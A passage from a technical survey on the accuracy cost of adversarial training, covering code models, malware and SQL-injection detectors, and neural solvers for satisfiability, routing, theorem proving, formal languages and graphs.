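Results conflict most sharply on the adversarial training method that Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2020. It raised clean F1 in nearly all of their own comparisons, but when Jia and colleagues applied it to similar data, without pre-training, clean F1 fell every time. The drop was 0.3 points on Python summaries, 0.6 on Java summaries, 1.3 on code completion and 1.1 on clone detection. With a transformer, it was 1.4 points on Python summaries.

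The two groups may have used different methods. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on each original program alongside its altered version. Jia and colleagues say they followed the setup of Mądry and colleagues, whose objective contains only altered inputs. If they left out the original programs, that could explain the difference, because their staggered schedule brings those programs back and turns the accuracy loss into a gain. In tests by Yefet and colleagues, adversarially fine-tuning code2vec on only altered programs lowered F1 by 15 points. This explanation fits the most results, but nobody has tested it by changing only the share of original programs.

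Weak baselines probably explain some of the other gains. SPACE's advantage with CodeBERT shrank from 3.9 points to 0.2 in a second study, where the standard model started 2.3 points higher. The advantage did not shrink with GraphCodeBERT, whose standard model started 1.9 points lower in the second study, so better baselines do not always remove the gain. The largest rise in the 2020 study also started from a low score, but a score can be low because the dataset is hard as well as because the model had too little training.

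Where researchers have separated the two effects, random variation accounts for more of the gain in clean accuracy than worst-case search does. Random shifts produced at least half of SPACE's gain, and most of the gain in the 2020 study did not depend on a search for names. Random variation doesn't always help, however. In the SPACE experiments, randomly edited copies of real programs raised CodeBERT's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered GraphCodeBERT's by 0.6.

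The type of label is a poor predictor of how hardening affects accuracy. Hardening should reduce accuracy most where labels follow convention, as method names do, and least where they depend on the code's behaviour. Yet the 2020 gains were on method names, CLAWSAT's largest gain was on summaries, and MARVEL lost accuracy when classifying programs by the problem they solve. A likely reason is that most of these networks are far from the best possible accuracy. A network with an F1 of 33 has so much room to improve that the gains from better training can outweigh the loss from giving up some evidence. If so, the losses that theory predicts would appear only in much stronger models.

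Weak attacks make it easier to improve on both measures. The attack in the CLAWSAT experiments, which edits one randomly chosen place, lowered the F1 of a standard network by only about 7 points. Letting it edit five places lowered CLAWSAT's own score under attack from 40.70 to 38.10. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already developed a stronger attack in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*. It improved on the best earlier attack by 52% on the same type of network by also optimising where to make the edits. Robustness to a mild attack may reduce accuracy only slightly, as with a small $\beta$ in TRADES.

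Yefet and colleagues' choice of test programs ruled out a gain in accuracy, but this explains only one of the conflicting results. The later studies measured clean accuracy on programs that the standard model could get wrong, so their mixed results need another explanation.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train the same network in five ways, each with its own tuning:

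1. Standard training until accuracy on separate validation programs stops improving.
2. Standard training with as many updates as the hardened networks receive.
3. Half original programs and half randomly edited copies.
4. Half original programs and half copies chosen by a search for the highest loss.
5. Only copies chosen by the search.

Comparing the first two networks would show the effect of extra updates, comparing the second with the third would show the effect of variety, and comparing the third with the fourth would show the effect of searching for the worst edit. The fifth would show whether leaving out the original programs causes the losses that Jia and colleagues found. Existing studies each include some of these networks, but none includes all five.

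Each network in the experiment would learn two tasks from the same programs. In one, convention sets the labels, as with method names. In the other, behaviour sets them, as with the problem a program solves. If convention matters, the search should lower accuracy more on names than on behaviour, and the difference should grow as the networks get better. Repeating the experiment with larger models would test the second prediction. Even in 2026, Duan and colleagues hardened only CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, although they also attacked two newer models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

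The final attack should search for new edits against each finished network, combine several edits, and include at least one kind of edit that was not used to train any of the networks. The test set also has to be large. Suppose that on 10% of programs, one of two networks is right and the other is wrong. The difference in their accuracy then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$ for $n$ test programs. With the 2,732 C functions used to test SPACE, that is 0.6 percentage points, too large to detect a half-point loss in accuracy. With 40,000 programs, it is 0.16 points. Each method would still need several training runs, because networks with different random starts also differ in accuracy.

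## What does hardening cost in malware and injection detectors?

A malware detector has to find a few malicious files among a very large number of harmless ones, so overall accuracy says little about how useful it is. The detector gives each file a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more malware. Researchers therefore often fix the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless files that set off an alarm, and compare detection rates, the share of malicious files that do. If $D_\alpha$ is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, then

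$$\text{cost}_\alpha = D_\alpha(\text{standard}) - D_\alpha(\text{hardened}).$$

Suppose a company scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious. With invented detection rates of 95% and 85%, two thresholds give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Malware detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 99.00% |
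| 0.1% | 850 | 999 | 46.0% | 99.89% |

If hardening lowers detection at the 0.1% rate from 85% to 70%, the company misses another 150 malicious files, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.015 percentage points.

Malware detectors also differ from image classifiers in that attackers mostly want one kind of error. They want malicious files to pass as harmless and rarely gain from making harmless files look malicious, so a defence can concentrate on altered versions of malicious files.

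### Monotonic classifiers

It is easy to add harmless content to a malicious program, but hard to remove the parts that do the damage. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this difference. It represents a program by a list of features $x$, each 1 if the program has a certain property and 0 otherwise. A classifier $f$ is monotonic if switching features from 0 to 1 never lowers its score:

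$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

If an attacker can only switch features on, every version $x'$ in the perturbation set satisfies $x' \ge x$, and so

$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} f(x') = f(x).$$

The unaltered file has the lowest score the attacker can reach. The detection rate under attack therefore equals the rate on unaltered files, and training doesn't require a search for attacks.

A monotonic detector can't lower a program's score because it has harmless features. For example, an ordinary detector might add 3 points if a program encrypts many files, subtract 1 for each of three features common in ordinary software, and raise an alarm at 2 points or more. Ransomware without the ordinary features scores 3, and a backup program with all of them scores 0. An attacker can lower the ransomware's score to 0 by adding the three features. Without the subtractions, the ransomware and the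 backup program both score 3, so the detector must flag both or neither. Keeping the false-alarm rate fixed may mean letting the ransomware through.

Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of features from an earlier detector and kept all or part of eight, leaving about 100,000 of 200,000 features. They reversed some of the features they kept. For example, a signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so the feature is 1 when the signature is absent. They trained boosted decision trees on programs scanned before a given date and tested them on the next 40,000 scans. Averaged over five dates, the ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false alarms, and the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% with 1.0%. The loss in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points across the dates. The comparison does not separate the effect of monotonicity from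 that of discarding half the features.

Using both classifiers and flagging a file when either one raises an alarm removes most of the loss. To keep false alarms near 1%, each needs a stricter threshold than it would use alone. One such pair detected 73% of malware, close to the ordinary classifier's 74%. At its stricter threshold, the monotonic classifier detected 56%, and no amount of added content can hide those files. Compared with using the monotonic classifier alone, the pair's ordinary detection is about 11 points higher and its guaranteed detection is about 6 points lower.

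Microsoft has used monotonic models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus software since late 2018. The monotonic models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. The choice of features also matters. Some malware Microsoft encountered carried valid signatures because its makers had obtained certificates by impersonating real businesses. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by trusting only well-known signers with a clean record, while Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates.

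*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one by changing how it computes its features. This suggests that the features matter more than the monotonic rule, so a large accuracy loss may mean that the features are too coarse.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested richer features on 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. Most detectors for such apps look for a fixed list of strings, such as permissions and function names, and ignore all others. Their detector, MalSets, reads every string. A text encoder and a small network turn each string $s$ in an app $S$ into a list of numbers $\phi_j(s)$, and the detector keeps only the largest value in each position:

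$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \phi_j(s), \qquad \text{score}(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, and the weights $w_j$ are non-negative, so the score can't fall. The network that computes $\phi_j$ doesn't need non-negative weights. The table compares four designs with and without the monotonic constraint, using F1 on ordinary apps rather than detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate.

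| Design | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotonic | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| Neural network with a fixed list | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |

MalSets lost the smallest share of its score (20.2%), although the linear classifier lost fewer points. Even with the constraint, MalSets did slightly better than the unconstrained network with a fixed list. The attacks could only add content, and none of them fooled any fully monotonic detector. The strongest attack fooled the unconstrained version of MalSets on more than 96% of the malware that version had detected.

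Reading every string helps because it separates apps that would otherwise look alike. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic detector must give it at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues found that this affects 32% of malware when the detector sees only 10,000 selected strings, but 3% when it sees them all. The guarantee covers only added features, not attackers who can disguise or remove malicious ones.

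### Adversarial training

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) represented Windows programs by 22,761 features, each recording whether a program uses a certain system function. As in the monotonic approach, the attacker could switch features on but not off. The team adversarially trained an ordinary neural network, altering only the malicious examples. One version of the search for these alterations took 50 small gradient steps through values between 0 and 1, then rounded each feature up or down at a random cut-off. Another version switched on every feature with a large enough gradient at each step. The team also tried an earlier method, which raises the network's "harmless" output. The last column of the table below gives the detection rate under the most successful of five attacks.

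| Training | False alarms | Malware detected | Detected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.2% | 91.9% | 0.3% |
| Search with random rounding | 11.8% | 94.3% | 65.0% |
| Search by large gradients | 8.2% | 92.4% | 31.6% |
| Earlier method | 4.3% | 86.0% | 30.7% |

Random rounding gave by far the most robustness, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on a test set in which half the files were malicious. In the company with a million files, the same change would catch 24 more malicious files but cause about 36,000 more false alarms, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points.

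You can't tell from most rows how much detection was lost at a fixed false-alarm rate, because their false-alarm rates differ. The exception is the search by large gradients, which had the same false-alarm rate as standard training and detected half a percentage point more malware. That difference is 19 of 3,800 malicious test files, small enough to be chance. All these false-alarm rates are far too high for practical use.

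Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, measured the loss at a more realistic false-positive rate of 0.1%. They started with MalConv, a network that reads a program file byte by byte and already detected 96.1% of malware at that rate. They then continued training it on equal numbers of original and altered files. The alterations had to leave the program working, which made finding them slow. They estimated that one pass through the data with an existing attack would take about 31 years on a single worker. With faster code, weaker attacks and more than 140 workers, a pass took between one and ten days.

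Training against an attack that moves code within a file lowered the detection rate only to between 95.0% and 95.5%. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 16% when the attack used in training made three passes through each file, and to 9% when it made ten. Training on random changes of the same kind, without a search, lowered the success rate only to 78%.

When a network was trained against an attack that adds bytes to the end of a file, with additions of up to 5% of the file's length, its detection of unaltered malware at a 0.1% false alarm rate fell from 96% to 17%. The attack also became more successful. A network that barely separates malware from harmless files needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so a small drop in a malicious file's score is enough to hide it. Limiting the additions in training to 1% avoided this problem and cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 30%,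 including against larger additions.

Skipping the search did not reduce the number of lost detections. When Lucas and colleagues hid a random 25% of each program's executable bytes before classification, detection fell from 96% to 56%, and the code-moving attack still succeeded 65% of the time.

Most newer studies also find a loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied adversarial training to Magika, Google's model for recognising file types. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97%, and to below 90% with a stronger training attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that are continually retrained as malware changes. Stronger adversarial training lowered their detection of unaltered malware, and the paper argues that continual adaptation worsens this trade-off.

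*RoMA* (2025) reports the opposite for malware attribution, the task of identifying who is behind a malicious program. Its adversarially trained network was more accurate on unaltered files than every other method in the comparison, including MalConv. But attribution starts from files already known to be malicious, so the result doesn't measure false alarms on harmless software. RoMA also adds a penalty for inconsistent answers, which could explain part of its gain.

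Herzog and colleagues tested an unconstrained and a monotonic version of the detector MalSets. Each month, analysts labelled the 400 apps about which the detector was least certain, and the detector trained on them. When an attacker altered every malicious app, the unconstrained version learned from the altered apps that analysts labelled, and its F1 was 36.7. Its F1 fell to 30.3 when the attacker kept altering apps until the detector was confident enough that analysts would not check them. The monotonic version scored 38.4 in both cases. Retraining on attacked files preserved more accuracy than the monotonic design when there was no attack, but gave less protection against an attacker who could avoid the analysts.

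### Voting over shortened copies

Monotonicity offers no guarantee if an attacker can replace or delete bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee for any combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a certain number of bytes. The method makes thousands of copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability $p$, classifies every shortened copy, and combines the results by vote. The classifier is also trained on shortened files, because a normally trained one would do badly on them.

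Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. The chance that a copy loses all of them is $p^r$, and when that happens, the altered file produces the same shortened copies as the original. The attack can therefore change the vote by at most $1-p^r$. If a share $\mu$ of the copies votes for the right answer, it keeps its majority as long as $\mu - (1-p^r) \ge 1/2$, which gives

$$r \le \frac{\log(3/2-\mu)}{\log p}.$$

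Huang and colleagues proved that replacements are the worst case, so the same limit applies to insertions and deletions. With $p = 0.995$, the guarantee covers 138 bytes if the vote is unanimous and 101 if only 90% of the copies agree.

A higher deletion rate is more likely to remove the attacker's changes, but it also removes more of the evidence. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the classifier sees about 5,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file. The table shows results on two collections of Windows programs, with the false alarm rate fixed at 0.5%. The detection rates are estimates calculated from the reported accuracies.

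| Collection | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Detection rate (estimate) | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | 98% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 95% | 6 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 97% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 93% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 68% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | 98% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 85% | 22 bytes |
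| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 74% | 68 bytes |

Because the false alarm rate is held constant and about half the files are malicious, each point of lost accuracy means about two points of lost detection. The same 99% deletion rate reduced detection by about 2 points on Sleipnir2 but 24 on VTFeed. Sleipnir2's harmless files all came from one Windows installation with about 300 added packages, so fragments of them may be unusually easy to recognise. VTFeed was collected from files submitted to a scanning service, so it is probably closer to what a detector would process in use.

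The guarantees are small, since 137 bytes is typically about 0.06% of a Sleipnir2 file and some known attacks change millions of bytes. Even so, the method had the lowest attack success rate against four of six published attacks, including some that change far more bytes than the guarantee covers. Certification is also slow, taking 65 hours of computing for the Sleipnir2 test files at a 95% deletion rate, or about 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes in total for ordinary classification.

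If votes from far fewer than half the copies are enough to flag a file, an attacker has to change many more votes to hide malware. Huang and colleagues adjusted the vote this way and raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. Harmless files get weaker guarantees, but this matters little because few attackers target them.

### Documents and database queries

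PDF documents and database queries follow a stricter grammar than a string of bytes, and a defence can use that grammar to decide which changes to cover. A PDF file is a tree of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts to retrain detectors on altered PDFs drastically increased false alarms. The paper instead measures changes by the parts of the tree that an attacker inserts or deletes, and trains detectors to be provably robust to a small number of these changes, aiming to keep false alarms low.

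SQL injection hides a database command in text that a website expects to be ordinary input, such as a surname. A simple filter adds points for each suspicious pattern and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. If it never subtracts points, the filter is monotonic, meaning that extra harmless text can't lower the score. A trained classifier that also subtracts points for harmless patterns may cause fewer false alarms, for instance on a forum where programmers discuss SQL, but an attacker can then lower the score by adding harmless text.

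Monotonicity is a weaker defence for queries than for programs, because the same SQL command can often be written in several ways, and an attacker may be able to remove a flagged pattern without changing what the command does. Adversarial training on rewritten commands could help a filter detect them, but it could also make the filter more likely to flag legitimate text that resembles them. On a site with a million legitimate requests a day, a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would block another 1,000 of them.

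## Does the cost vanish when the correct label can be computed?

Wrongly labelled alterations probably explain some of the accuracy that text classifiers lose through hardening. In some tasks, a computer can prevent these errors by working out the correct label after any edit. For example, it can check whether a logical formula has a solution or whether a string obeys a grammar. For data from a known random process, it can calculate the most likely label. If researchers update the labels this way and hardening still lowers accuracy, the loss must have another cause.

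### Satisfiable formulas

Boolean satisfiability asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The usual form is a series of clauses that must all hold. Each clause lists literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. For example, setting all three variables to true satisfies

$$(a \lor b)\land(\lnot a \lor b)\land(\lnot b \lor c).$$

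Deleting $\lnot b$ from the last clause leaves $(c)$, and the same solution still works. Deleting $c$ instead leaves $(\lnot b)$, so $b$ must be false. The first clause then requires $a$ to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the formula has no solution.

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, used this observation to define changes that preserve a formula's answer, so the formula doesn't have to be solved again. In a satisfiable formula, the attacker may add or delete literals as long as every clause keeps at least one literal that a known solution makes true. In an unsatisfiable formula, the attacker may add new clauses, or delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because both changes make the formula harder to satisfy.

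NeuroSAT is a graph network that passes messages between literals and clauses to predict whether a formula has a solution. One attack on it represents the presence of each literal in each clause as a number between 0 and 1, uses gradients to adjust these numbers, and then samples discrete edits from them. Before the attack, NeuroSAT correctly classified 79% of satisfiable formulas. A single gradient step cut this to 26%, and the full attack, which could change up to 5% of the literals, cut it below 20%. Random edits left it at 74%. Two conventional solvers solved the altered unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals, so those formulas were difficult only for the network.

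Geisler and colleagues then trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes through the data, with altered versions of 5% of the formulas. They compared the resulting network with the standard network and with one trained on 10% more formulas. All three networks trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

| Test formulas | Standard | 10% more data | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
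| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB, an outside benchmark | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| UNI3SAT, an outside benchmark | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |

Clean accuracy rose on every set except SATLIB, where results varied by several points between runs. Accuracy on the training formulas fell from 89.0% to 88.8%, which suggests that the altered formulas acted as regularisation. The fine-tuned network also received 17% more training than the standard one, which may explain some of the gain.

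The fine-tuned network is still far from robust. Half of the formulas are satisfiable, so a network that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have 50% robust accuracy, only 4 points less than the fine-tuned network has on the smaller formulas. Geisler and colleagues also kept the fine-tuning mild, changing at most 1% of the literals in satisfiable formulas, because larger changes during training harmed the network. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a network could become highly robust without losing accuracy.

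Geisler and colleagues also argue that no trade-off is necessary, since a perfect solver is right about every formula, altered or not. But satisfiability is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every formula in polynomial time. A network of practical size will make mistakes, and reducing its mistakes on altered formulas might still increase those on ordinary ones.

### Shorter and longer routes

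The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Geisler and colleagues found a way to add a city $Z$ and still know the best route. If $w(A,B)$ is the distance between two cities, visiting $Z$ between them adds

$$w(A,Z)+w(Z,B)-w(A,B)$$

to the trip. Suppose this detour is smaller between two neighbours $P$ and $Q$ on the old best route than between any other pair of cities. Then the new best route is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$. Removing $Z$ from any new route leaves a route through the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best, so every new route is at least as long as the old best plus the smallest detour.

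Adding five cities to a map was enough to make one neural solver's routes more than 2% longer than the shortest possible. A simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest remaining city does about as well on ordinary maps, where its routes are 2.3% longer than the shortest. Geisler and colleagues did not harden their routing networks.

*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on routing problems and found a loss in performance. The attack moves cities to make the network's route longer relative to the best one. Training rewards short routes, so it needs no labels, and an exact solver computes the best route for testing. The table shows the average excess length over the best route, so lower is better. When there are three networks, the system keeps the shortest of their routes on each map.

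| Training | Networks | 100 cities | 100 cities, attacked | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.144% | 35.803% | 0.736% |
| Adversarial maps only | 1 | 0.365% | 0.330% | 2.151% |
| Adversarial maps only | 3 | 0.255% | 0.243% | 1.884% |
| Ordinary and adversarial maps, weighted by difficulty | 3 | 0.135% | 0.316% | 0.683% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 3 | 0.118% | 0.217% | 0.614% |

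Plain adversarial training more than doubled the excess length on ordinary maps. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited capacity, and using three networks recovered part of the loss. Adding ordinary maps to the training of three networks recovered more, cutting the excess from 0.255% to 0.135%, though the weighting by difficulty may have contributed. This is consistent with the results for code models, where several losses seem to come from leaving the original programs out of training.

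Zhou and colleagues' own method also trains on both kinds of map, and a small extra network decides which maps each of its three solvers learns from. The method beat the standard solver on ordinary maps, but the main comparison doesn't include three solvers trained only on ordinary maps, which might also have beaten the single standard solver. The attack was also weak against hardened networks. After plain adversarial training, the excess was smaller on attacked maps than on ordinary ones (0.330% against 0.365%), so on average the attack failed to make the maps harder.

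Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, report that adversarial training improved results on ordinary maps for solvers that balance several goals at once, such as two different measures of distance. They fine-tuned the networks on equal shares of ordinary and adversarial maps. On ordinary maps with 150 cities, the gap to a conventional solver fell from 1.69% to 0.81% for one network and from 1.48% to 0.63% for another. With 200 cities, the first network barely improved (2.29% to 2.17%). The hardened networks had extra training. The robustness tests used maps with clustered cities instead of a new attack on each hardened network.

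### Equivalent theorems

A neural theorem prover writes proofs in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step, so a wrong proof can't count as a success however the statement is worded. But the wording still affects whether a prover finds a proof. According to *MathAdv* (2026), most provers solve the original problem and fail on an equivalent version more often than they do the reverse.

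In *EvolProver*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on rewritten theorems. Seven rules changed the form of a statement without changing its meaning, for example by reordering its assumptions. On FormalMATH-Lite, a set of 425 problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 44.71% to 53.86%. But the training data also included new theorems written by a language model, so the rewrites explain at most part of the gain. The method is data augmentation, not adversarial training. The prover remained sensitive to changes in a problem, solving 52.2% of a set of inequalities but only 34.0% of versions altered in ways that people find easy to handle.

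A prover can become less sensitive to wording without retraining. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed number of attempts among several rewrites of a statement and accept any proof that Lean verifies. The rewriting steps are valid proof steps, so a proof of the rewritten statement gives a proof of the original.

Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time with one wording and 20% with another. With 32 attempts on a single wording, the prover solves the problem 27.5% of the time in the first case and 99.9% in the second. With 16 attempts on each wording, it succeeds with probability

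$$1 - 0.99^{16}\times 0.80^{16} \approx 97.6\%,$$

whichever wording it receives. Splitting the attempts costs 2.3 points when the original wording was the easy one and gains 70 when it was the hard one. Olejniczak and colleagues report better robustness and more solved problems overall for the same number of attempts.

### When one flipped bit changes the label

In all of these tasks, the attacker's edits either preserve the answer or come with a new best answer. Requiring a constant label anyway can force a classifier to be wrong. For example, the parity language contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. The string 1011 has three 1s and is outside the language, but flipping any one bit puts it inside, so a classifier that keeps the same label after the flip must get one of the two strings wrong.

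Assume that all strings of $n$ bits are equally likely and that the attacker can flip one bit. Under the original-label definition, a classifier that is robust at a string must give the same answer for all $n$ of its neighbours, and every one of those answers is wrong. Each misclassified string is a neighbour of at most $n$ robust ones, so there are at least as many misclassified strings as robust ones. Therefore

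$$A_{\text{clean}} + A_{\text{robust}} \le 1.$$

When robust accuracy is measured against the original labels after an attacker flips one bit, a correct parity checker has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a classifier that always answers "even" has 50% of each. Adversarial training with the original labels would train the network to give the wrong answer for every flipped string. If the label is recomputed after the flip, as in the stricter true-label definition, the correct checker scores 100% on both measures. Requiring the attacker to flip exactly two bits would also make the test fair, because two flips never change parity.

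Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, studied seven such languages, the Tomita grammars, for which a finite automaton gives the correct label of every string. In two of the languages, including one that requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, the nearest string with the other label is on average one edit away. The researchers therefore ran their attacks on three other languages, and counted a single edit as a successful attack only if it changed the network's answer but not the automaton's.

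Five kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one symbol at a time, learned the languages well from short strings. On strings of 200 symbols that they classified correctly, two kinds never failed under attack and two kept at least 96% of their answers. The simplest, the Elman network, kept only 4% on valid strings from one language, and did worse as the strings got longer. None of the networks had been hardened against attack. The two that never failed had apparently learned the rule well enough from ordinary examples to be robust without losing accuracy.

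Training data can also include edited strings with the correct new labels. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) describes making near misses by randomly inserting, replacing or deleting a few symbols in valid strings. A network can learn from these examples where the boundary between valid and invalid strings lies, whereas keeping the old labels would teach it the wrong boundary.

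### Graphs from a known random process

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, asked how often the usual attacks on graph networks change the correct answer. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with a 0.63% chance of an edge between two nodes of the same class and a 0.15% chance between two nodes of different classes. Each node also had numerical features that differed on average between the classes. Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of any node before and after an attack.

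Each edge from a node to a class makes that class about 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely relative to the other. Ignoring its features, a node with three neighbours in class A and one in class B is about $4.2^2$, or 18, times as likely to belong to A as to B. Two more edges to B make the classes equally likely, and a third makes B more likely. Nodes in these graphs have only about four edges on average, so a budget of three changes is large.

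The table shows how often adding edges to nodes of the other class changed a node's most likely class. With weak features, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using the features alone and 91.7% of the time when it also uses the graph's edges. With strong features, the edges add little to its accuracy.

| Edges added | Weak features | Strong features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.2% |
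| 2 | 25.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 3.4% |
| Two more than the node already had | 99.4% | 9.1% |

Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it keeps its original answer after the correct one has changed, which is what Tramèr and colleagues called excessive invariance in images. To measure it, they let $R(f)$ be the average number of edge changes that a classifier $f$ withstands, relative to each node's number of edges. $R(f,g)$ counts only the changes made while the best classifier $g$ also keeps its answer. The over-robust share is then

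$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

For a standard graph network with fairly weak features, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness when the attacker could change as many edges as the node had. Under a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Letting the network also use the known labels of other nodes reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. On a real citation network, half of the articles with a single link kept their predicted class through more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness there too, but they can't confirm it because nobody knows the true probabilities behind that graph.

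They also adapted the proof by Suggala and colleagues, which uses a true-label definition of robustness, to a classifier that labels a newly added node in a graph. Their objective adds two penalties to the ordinary error, one for changing an answer that should stay the same and one for keeping an answer that should change. The best classifier has the lowest ordinary error and incurs neither penalty, so it minimises the sum however the penalties are weighted. Any other classifier that minimises the sum must have the same ordinary error. The proof requires that the network can represent the best classifier, and it doesn't show that training would find it.

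*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a graph neural network that decodes error measurements in quantum computing. An adversary learns by trial and error which changes to the measurements make the network fail. The paper reports that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%, and the adversary's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained adversary then found a different weak point, so the drop in the original adversary's success rate overstates the protection. Changing a measurement can also change which answer is most likely. If the training labels weren't updated to match, some of the 1.5-point loss in accuracy could come from teaching the decoder wrong answers.
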